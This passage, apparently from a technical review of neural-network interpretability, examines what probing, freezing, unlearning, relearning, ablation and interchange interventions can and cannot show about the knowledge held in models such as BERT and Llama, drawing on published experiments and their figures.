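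However, the inputs may not have matched. The network that scored 0.840 also received a segmentation mask, in which another network had marked the kidneys and any cysts and tumours it found. This mask comes close to supplying the answer. The description of the probes does not specify their input. The fine-tuned scores in the table are averages over the left and right kidneys.

| Classifier | Input | AUC |
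|---|---|---|
| Best probe on a random encoder | not stated | 0.544 |
| Best probe on SuPreM | not stated | 0.605 |
| Fine-tuned SuPreM | whole scan | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuned SuPreM | scan cropped to the kidneys | 0.712 |
| Fine-tuned SuPreM | cropped scan and full mask | 0.840 |

Fine-tuning gained only about 0.02 over the probes on the same input if the probes received whole scans, and about 0.11 if they received cropped scans. The full difference of 0.235 is the right comparison only if the probes also received the mask.

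Even a gap on matched inputs would not show that fine-tuning revealed existing knowledge. Fine-tuning adjusted the encoder's weights on 2,167 labelled scans, so it could have taught the encoder what a lesion looks like. It could also have made the encoder respond more strongly to lesions, so that even a small one, typically about 1.2 cm across, affected the average over the scan.

Pretraining did help when Liang and colleagues trained a more detailed lesion detector, which reached 0.768 starting from SuPreM and 0.541 starting from random weights. But SuPreM may have supplied general features that helped the network learn about lesions quickly, rather than an existing ability to recognise them. To find out what the encoder had learned in pretraining, a researcher could train a non-linear decoder on its frozen, unaveraged values and compare it with the same decoder trained on a frozen random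 encoder.

### When a fresh decoder fails

A fresh decoder can fail because its training got stuck, because it had too few examples, or because the encoder stores the information in a form that the decoder cannot learn to read. Accuracy on the training examples helps narrow down the cause. If the decoder fits them perfectly but fails on new inputs, more examples might help. If it can't fit them, the problem may be the learning rate or the decoder's design.

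A positive control tests whether the decoder could have succeeded. Suppose a researcher suspects that an early encoder in the Collatz task has not learned to compute carries. The researcher could append the correct carries to the encoder's representations and train the same decoder again. If the decoder still fails, its original failure was no evidence about the carries. If it now succeeds, the encoder probably did not supply the carries in a form that this decoder could learn to use from this amount of data.

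Reusing an old decoder avoids the problem of training a new one, but makes it more likely that the encoder's output won't match the format the decoder was trained on. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition networks on German, then only on French. To see how much German was left, they connected the encoder, as it changed, to the decoder from before the switch. After 4,000 updates on French, the pair predicted the next piece of a German transcript correctly 25.9 per cent of the time. The decoder scored 25.4 per cent with shuffled input, so it was using almost nothing from the encoder.

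Yet linear probes on the encoder's early layers identified German speech sounds better than probes on a network trained only on French. The encoder had kept some of what it learned from German, but the old decoder could no longer use it.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A network can also stop showing a capability in its outputs while keeping most of the computation behind it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned the transformers to count b, on strings that always had one more b than a. A network could solve the new task by counting a as before and adding 1.

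Many of the networks seem to have kept the ability to count occurrences of a after fine-tuning. They stopped giving the count, but a linear probe could usually still recover it from their internal values. In networks fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an intact capability a wrapper.

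Retraining the networks to count a took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had learned to count b but never a. If b had been common in the original training, 100 to 1,000 steps were enough.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Most versions still produced twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories after the first step, so they had not lost the capability. One method, which they call randomisation, brought the share down to that of a model whose original training had contained no twists:

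| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Randomisation, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models ended at about the same level and differed only in the early steps. The samples may also have been small, since nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of one sixteenth. The loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

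### Recovering facts after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained network without training it again from scratch. Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of success. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Unlearning a fact should leave no information about it in the final weights. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning its founding year should not be predictably different.

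Retraining a network on a fact would teach the fact again, so Deeb and Roger retrained on some of the removed facts and tested on others. They chose facts that do not help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied three unlearning methods to the language model Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 more. Their measure was

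recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Guessing among four choices gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the rate would be above zero even if every fact had been removed. But 88 per cent is far above what guessing could produce, so most of the facts must have survived.

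The results were different for invented birthdays, which the experimenters had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. As a control, a model that had never learned the birthdays was given the same retraining and reached at most 31.2 per cent, so retraining on some birthdays did not teach the others. The facts did come back with an earlier version of the dataset, which had accidentally included a few names twice with different birthdays, so even small flaws in the data can reverse the result.

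Low recovery does not prove removal either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different way, retraining the network on some facts would not recover the rest. To test whether their method could detect facts hidden individually, Deeb and Roger built a network that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, and it reached 98 per cent accuracy. They then froze the first half and applied unlearning to the second, while training the network to keep other birthdays. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35 per cent, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent.

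### Probing unlearned networks

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for removed knowledge in several unlearned language models by training a new decoder at each layer to write out answers to questions. Linear probes that only chose among multiple-choice answers had suggested that the unlearning method RMU worked well. The new decoders recovered much more knowledge, so the earlier result depended partly on what the probes were trained to predict.

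These decoders were trained on 80 per cent of the removed questions and tested on the rest. In one test, 400 questions covered only 20 invented authors. Unless the split kept all questions about an author together, some answers may have been easier to guess from others in the training data. The main comparisons also do not include a model that never learned the facts.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) show why that comparison matters in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They made image classifiers forget one class of picture, froze everything except the readout, and fitted a new readout with labelled examples of all the classes. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image collections with 10 and 100 classes.

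| Network | CIFAR-10, own readout (%) | CIFAR-10, new readout (%) | CIFAR-100, own readout (%) | CIFAR-100, new readout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 79.0 |
| Unlearned by raising the loss (NegGrad+) | 0 | 67.1 | 0 | 67.2 |
| Retrained from scratch without the class | 0 | 77.4 | 0 | 85.2 |

On CIFAR-10, a new readout restores almost all the accuracy of the network unlearned with random labels. A network retrained without the class also reaches 77.4 per cent, because features learned from other pictures are enough to recognise the class. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network even beats the original. The unlearned network scores 15 points higher than the retrained one on CIFAR-10, and only this difference suggests that something specific to the class survived.

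*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also found that a linear probe could recover forgotten classes after several unlearning methods, and it likewise included a retrained network for comparison.

### Relearning speed as a test

If a network relearns a skill faster than a comparable network that never had it, some of the original learning probably survived. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this effect in human memory in 1885 and called it savings. For networks that start from the same score, it can be written as

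savings ratio = training needed by a never-taught network / training needed by the network under test

If a network that fails the test then learns the skill much faster than a network that was never taught it, this suggests that the skill was hidden, whereas a similar learning time suggests that it was absent. Without the never-taught network for comparison, a fast recovery is hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger objected to relearning time as a measure because it usually lacks a reliable baseline of this kind.

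Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely a model could reproduce news articles from its training data. The original model scored 56.3, and two unlearning methods lowered this to 22.5 and 13.9. After brief retraining on a few of the removed articles, the scores rose to 73.2 and 78.9. Since these are higher than the original score, the retraining must have taught the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost.

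Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, supplied the missing baseline by training transformers to predict moves in chess games while leaving every reply to check out of the loss. These networks saw the replies as input but were never trained to predict them. Other networks learned to reply to check and then lost the skill, either through unlearning or because training on it stopped. Marosi and Antal then trained all the networks on the replies.

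Starting from the same score, networks that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training data as those that had once had it, so the apparently lost skill had largely survived. But the never-taught networks still needed less than 1 per cent of the data that a network with random weights needed, or 3.1 to 7.5 per cent counting some warm-up steps without the replies. If they had been compared only with a network trained from scratch, they would have seemed to have the skill hidden in them already.

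The never-taught networks had learned much of the skill from the other moves. One of them gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check. But when there were several legal replies, its top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 64 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a fully trained network and 30 per cent by chance.

An even more extreme case came from a network trained on molecules written as text, where a digit marks the point at which a ring of atoms closes. Without training on those digits, the network gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps on them, the probability was 0.36. A network that was never taught a skill can therefore fail almost completely and then recover almost immediately.

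Marosi and Antal also taught the networks a false version of the chess rule, with the move labels systematically swapped, to check that they had not just become faster at learning anything. Networks starting from random weights took equally long to learn either version. The never-taught networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false version as for the true one, so their advantage came from knowledge relevant to real chess.

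Marosi and Antal also resumed training on data that contained no replies to check. This distinguishes a hidden skill from an absent one without teaching the skill. Within 12 steps, networks that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent gave 81 to 91 per cent of the relevant probability to legal replies. Networks that had never been taught the skill changed by less than 3 percentage points.

The savings ratio is not always so clear. For matching verbs to their subjects in ordinary text, it ranged from 0.8 to 2.7, partly because the removal methods had not reduced the skill to the never-taught level. Plantinga and colleagues' speech networks that had once learned German relearned it in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than networks trained only on French needed to learn it, a ratio of about 1.2. They were also 12.8 per cent faster than networks that had switched from English to French, so the advantage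 did not come only from having learned an earlier language. Long training on French had apparently erased most, but not all, of the German.

A network can also relearn slowly without having lost the information, because some unlearning methods deliberately make it hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods and recovered the information after trying many learning rates and training lengths. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on text with a similar sentence structure to the removed material brought back more of it than retraining on text about the same topic. With the unlearning method in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), removed facts did not return when the model was trained further on material it was meant to keep. That is encouraging, but training on some of the removed facts, as Deeb and Roger did, would be a harder test.

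A never-taught baseline for a large language model would usually require repeating pretraining without the facts being tested. Invented facts make this unnecessary, since no existing model knows them. But researchers have to add them by fine-tuning, and the birthday experiment suggests that some unlearning methods remove facts added this way more thoroughly than facts learned in pretraining. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

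## Does either test show what a component does in the finished network?

Neither test by itself shows what a component does in the finished network. Fitting a probe doesn't change what the network does, and freezing a component during training produces a different network from the one being studied. To learn what the component does, a researcher has to alter the finished network's internal state and watch the output. But these interventions can hide a real effect or create a false one.

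### Three causal questions

Suppose someone asks whether attention matters to a network that adds 7 to three-digit numbers. They could mean any of three things:

- Does the attention's output affect the network's answers now?
- Did training the attention help this network acquire the ability?
- Could a network have acquired the ability without training the attention?

Freezing a component during training and switching it off afterward can give different results. Smithline and Mascioli's network could learn this task with its attention frozen at random weights, but the fully trained version failed when they switched its attention off. Neither result shows whether training the attention helped the fully trained version learn. Training it may have sped up learning or led the network to a different method.

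Probing can't answer any of these questions, because the network would give the same outputs if nobody had fitted the probe. Freezing a component from the start directly tests whether the network can learn without training that component. If the score falls, training the component helped under those conditions. If the score doesn't fall, the component may still have contributed in an ordinary run, since other components can take over when it is frozen. Like freezing, fixing activations during training, as Singh and colleagues did, tests how an ability develops.

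Whether a state matters now requires an intervention on the finished network. The researcher replaces the state h with some altered state h′ and compares the outputs:

effect = D(h) − D(h′)

The result depends on the inputs, on the output measured and on the choice of h′.

### Decodable properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help a network choose between the three answers. They made one similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the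 same number of ordinary pairs.

They then probed each encoder for the property, using new sentences in which it varied. The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so it could do some computation of its own. It could not succeed just by memorising words, because the words that carried the property differed between its training and test sentences. The table gives the probe's accuracy on an LSTM encoder whose states they averaged over the sentence, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

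| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied (%) | Pretrained word vectors, property constant (%) | New word vectors, property varied (%) | New word vectors, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probe still did better than guessing when the encoder had learned its word vectors from scratch.

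The control was imperfect because some sentences in the "constant" sets probably had the other value. The experimenters labelled the sentences automatically, and their labels matched the probing benchmark's only 88 to 89 per cent of the time. An untrained encoder might also have scored above 50 per cent. The results show that a probe could find tense equally well whether or not tense could help with the task, but for these reasons they don't show that training taught the encoders about tense.

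Ravichander and colleagues removed the doubt about labels by using an artificial task. A network had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's started with the same letter, and they inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The c was useless for the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When they made the representation smaller, the probe did worse, while the network did its own task as well as before. A network whose representation is larger than its task requires apparently keeps details of the input that it doesn't need.

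### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's representations and measured how well it could still predict words. They first fitted a linear classifier for the property. If the rows of W are the classifier's weights for each class, and are linearly independent, the projection

h′ = (I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W) h

gives Wh′ = 0. Every class then gets the same score apart from a constant, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. With a single row, the formula reduces to the erasure of evenness in the Collatz network. A new classifier may still find the property along other directions, so the experimenters fitted another, removed its directions too, and continued until a new classifier did at most one point better than always choosing the commonest label.

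Removing any part of a representation might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's final representation when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
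|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is decodable but apparently unused. A probe found them far more often than guessing would, yet removing them slightly improved BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end. The contrast was weaker when they hid the word, as in BERT's training, because removing phrase boundaries then lowered accuracy by about 1 point, from 57.7 per cent.

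Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation across the six properties between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, partly because there are only six properties. It also relies on raw accuracy, although the probe's 93.5 per cent for types of name is only 7 points better than always choosing the most common label. Ranking the properties by the probe's gain over that baseline gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. But properties with more classes also lost more directions, which could explain this correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than either correlation, because one clear exception is enough to show that a network need not use a property at the place where a probe can decode it.

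Networks often do use the properties that probes can decode. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's internal states. This improved the model's choices on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. He also cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that how easily a property could be extracted, measured by description length, correlated with whether a model's predictions followed that property.

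### What else does removal destroy?

Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation, which left little information of any kind. Removing as many directions at random also reduced accuracy to 12.3 per cent. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged network and trained its output layer to use them. This restored accuracy to at least 92 per cent for the other five properties but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information as well.

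Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average representation of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE also removes few directions and has been proven to erase all linear information about the property. The table gives the percentage of words BERT got right, again with the word visible.

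| What the experimenters removed | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Property, by repeated projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
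| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In this rerun, which used more projections than the original, the old method did less harm than random removal for two of the three properties, so its results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. The newer methods do provide that evidence, because they clearly harm performance where random removal barely does. But the estimated effect is much smaller, with the removal of grammatical relations lowering performance by 7 or 15 points instead of 85.

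The two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, also give different results. A probe for grammatical relations scores 14.3 per cent after either one, but BERT loses twice as many correct words after mean projection as after LEACE. Equal probe scores therefore don't guarantee that two methods removed a property equally cleanly, and these losses are not a reliable measure of how much BERT relies on each property.

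BERT seems to use part of speech mainly to decide when a function word is needed. Elazar and colleagues found that when words were hidden from BERT, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT also began to replace function words with content words, for instance "and" with "rotate". In the rerun, both precise methods also greatly reduced accuracy on determiners and did not affect verbs, although the samples were small.

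### Units that decode well and units that matter

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probing and ablation in four image classifiers, including AlexNet. For one image class at a time, such as bookcases, they sorted the units of each layer by two properties. **Selectivity** was how much more strongly a unit responded to that class than to others, and **magnitude** was how active it was on average. They divided each layer's units into sixteen groups of equal size and fitted a linear probe to each group. They then set the group's outputs to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

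Probes did well both on groups of units that responded much more to the class than to others and on groups that responded much less. Ablation did the most harm only when it removed the group of units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active. Removing that group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. The junco, a small bird, never fell more than 60 places in any layer. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other groups mattered as well.

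Hayne and colleagues infer that linear probes often pick out units with little effect on performance, but their choice of ablation may explain part of this result. They measured damage to each class only on images of that class. A unit that responds to everything except bookcases is already near zero on images of bookcases, so setting it to zero changes little. The network could still be using that low value to identify bookcases. Testing this would require switching the unit on, for example by giving it the value it has for a picture of a dog. Setting a highly active unit to zero also makes a bigger change than setting a weakly active one to zero, so some link between activation magnitude and damage is expected.

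### When removal has no effect

When an experimenter removes one part of a network, other parts can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to make a network robust to missing parts.

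Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later layer adds 2.5 only if the first has failed to do so. Ablating the attention layer then lowers the score by just

3 − 2.5 = 0.5

although the layer was supplying 3 in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers push down the score of the model's most likely next word. If they push less when that score is lower, this too will make an ablated layer look less important than it is. An experimenter can get around the problem by measuring the layer's direct contribution to the score while holding the later layers at their usual values.

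A network can also have two pathways that are both active, either of which is sufficient alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main difficulty for causal methods. If the number-reading network's decoder reads evenness from two places and needs only one, ablating either place alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both ruins it. The obvious remedy is to ablate combinations of components, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing pairs would not be enough for a property with three or more sufficient sources.

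A property removed from one layer of BERT can reappear in later layers. Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one layer, ran the later layers as usual, and fitted new probes to them. With the input words visible, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal after removal from any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below after removal from later ones. The removal method, a projection, takes out only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers could rebuild the property from non-linear traces. An ablation early in a network may therefore have little effect because later layers rebuild what it removed. Probing those layers is a way to check for this that takes little compute.

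### Swapping states between inputs

A more demanding test is to predict exactly how the output should change. Suppose the hypothesis is that the number-reading network computes whether n is even, stores the result in some part of its state, and uses it to choose between n/2 and 3n + 1. An experimenter can give the network 170, which is even, but replace that part of the state with its value for 173, which is odd. If the hypothesis is right, the network should apply the odd rule to 170 and output 511, or 777 in base 8. Swapping the whole state would instead give 520, the answer for 173.

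Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score it by how often the network's output matches the hypothesised algorithm's over many pairs of inputs. If the match is close, they say the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The relevant part of the state is rarely a single unit, so they usually train an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that rewrites the state in new coordinates. They then swap one or more of those coordinates and convert the state back with φ⁻¹.

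Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can't show which algorithm a network uses if φ can be any invertible function. Under fairly weak conditions, every algorithm that solves a task then matches every network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different states and that some state at each layer can produce each output. After a swap, the new coordinates mix one input's value with the rest of another input's state, a combination that usually belongs to no real input. The experimenter can therefore choose φ so that φ⁻¹ maps this combination to a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, whether or not the network uses that algorithm.

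This also happened in practice. In one task, a language model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. The text stops as Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues trained flexible non-linear maps on Pythia models and got a perfect match even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task at about step 3,000, an eight-layer map matched almost perfectly at every checkpoint. The match from a linear map followed the model's performance more closely. The problem is that a flexible map, like a flexible probe, can do the task itself.

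Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but dispute its importance. They grant that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map exists, because the map gives the experimenter a way to control the network. But they deny that every such match is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. Restricting φ to linear functions is one way to rule out contrived maps.

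One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When they tested a non-linear map on names that were not in its training data, the match failed. Testing on new kinds of input therefore detects at least some empty matches. Requiring a linear map is harder to defend as a general rule, because some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that memorise sequences by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. A linear map could miss such a mechanism.

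### False matches with linear maps

Linear maps can mislead as well, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*. If φ is linear and the experimenter swaps one coordinate, the new state is

h′ = h_b + [a·(h_s − h_b)] v, with a·v = 1

where h_b is the state for the original input and h_s the state for the input that supplies the new value. The swap reads a difference along the direction a and writes it along the direction v. If φ is a rotation, a and v have to be the same, but a more general linear map lets them differ.

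Suppose one direction, d, separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another, s, at right angles to it, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Both have length 1. With a = d and v = d + cs, the swap reads gender and writes verb number, with the constant c setting the strength of the effect. The model will appear to use "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman", although no part of it connects gender to verb number. The experimenters found a map that produced this nonsensical rule in Pythia-1B. They also proved that rotations can create false matches, though only under stricter conditions.

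A more worrying example involves Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets 99.1 per cent of two-digit additions right. A plausible hypothesis is that, to add 27 and 64, the model computes whether to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. Replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 could change the answer from 91 to 81. But the map worked in a plane where one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and moving along the perpendicular direction added or subtracted 10. When the experimenters removed the whole plane, accuracy was still 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 per cent when they removed random planes.

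This is good evidence that the model doesn't need that plane to add, although compensation could have hidden a larger role. The geometry is further evidence against the carry variable. When the experimenters applied the same kind of map to subject-verb agreement, a single direction could both separate singular from plural subjects and control the verb, as we would expect of a variable the model uses. Restricting the map therefore makes a match more informative, but experimenters still have to check that the directions they read and write belong together.

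### Where does a network store what it knows?

Researchers often use these tests to locate knowledge in a particular layer, but the two tests can identify different layers. In BERT, with words visible, a probe could identify the 12 parts of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. Yet Elazar and colleagues found that removing this information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell by 41 points. With words hidden, a probe could identify part of speech accurately only in the last layers, but removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. These results come from the blunter removal method, so the exact layers are uncertain. Still, no one could have predicted from high probe scores at every layer that the damage would be concentrated near the end.

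Experiments on learning give yet another ranking of the layers. Belinkov reports that Tamkin and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of selected layers before fine-tuning a pretrained model. The layers whose pretrained weights mattered most for learning the new task did not match those where probes for the same task scored best.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit when changing a fact a model has learned, such as which city a landmark is in. In causal tracing, an experimenter adds noise to the model's input vectors for the landmark's name, restores the original state at one layer, and measures how far the right answer recovers. Some researchers had taken the layers with the strongest recovery to be where the model stores the fact, and so the best place to change it. But Hase,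 Bansal and colleagues could overwrite a fact by changing weights in other layers.

This can happen because a fact can pass through many layers between where it is computed and where it is used. Suppose the second of six encoder layers in the number-reading network computes whether n is even, layers 3 to 6 pass the result along, and the decoder uses it. A probe will succeed at every layer from the second onwards, and disrupting the state at any of those layers may spoil the answer. An editor could also reverse the network's treatment of even and odd numbers by changing the weights of layer 5 to flip the signal, although layer 5 did not help compute it.

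The question "Where is the fact stored?" is therefore too vague. A probe shows where a classifier can read the fact, disrupting states shows which ones the output depends on, and a successful edit shows where new weights can override the fact. None of these identifies the weights that originally supplied the fact. Removing layer 2's weights would test this more directly, but another layer might compensate, and the removal might also disrupt other things the layer does.

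### Same weights, different function

This difficulty can also arise with freezing. Freezing a component fixes its weights, and therefore how it computes outputs from inputs. But the component's contribution to the network also depends on what its inputs represent, and training the layers below can change that.

Take a frozen unit that computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are at first 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one. The unit then responds only when both digits are odd. If further training makes the earlier layers use 1 for even and 0 for odd, the same unit responds only when both digits are even. If x₁ and x₂ instead come to represent two carries, it responds only when both carries occur. The unit's weights, and so the function it computes from x₁ and x₂, are the same in all three cases.

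Training one part of a network can make another part work much better or much worse. Griffiths and Musolesi's frozen layers did much better once the embeddings below them had trained, while Plantinga and colleagues' old German decoder became almost useless once its encoder had trained on French.

Changes above a frozen component also matter, because if later layers stop using its output, the component still computes what it did before but no longer affects the answer. To find out whether a frozen component has kept its role, a researcher should compare its outputs on the same inputs before and after the other parts train, and run the same ablation both times. Similar outputs with a smaller ablation effect would suggest that the rest of the network now relies on the component less or compensates better for its loss.
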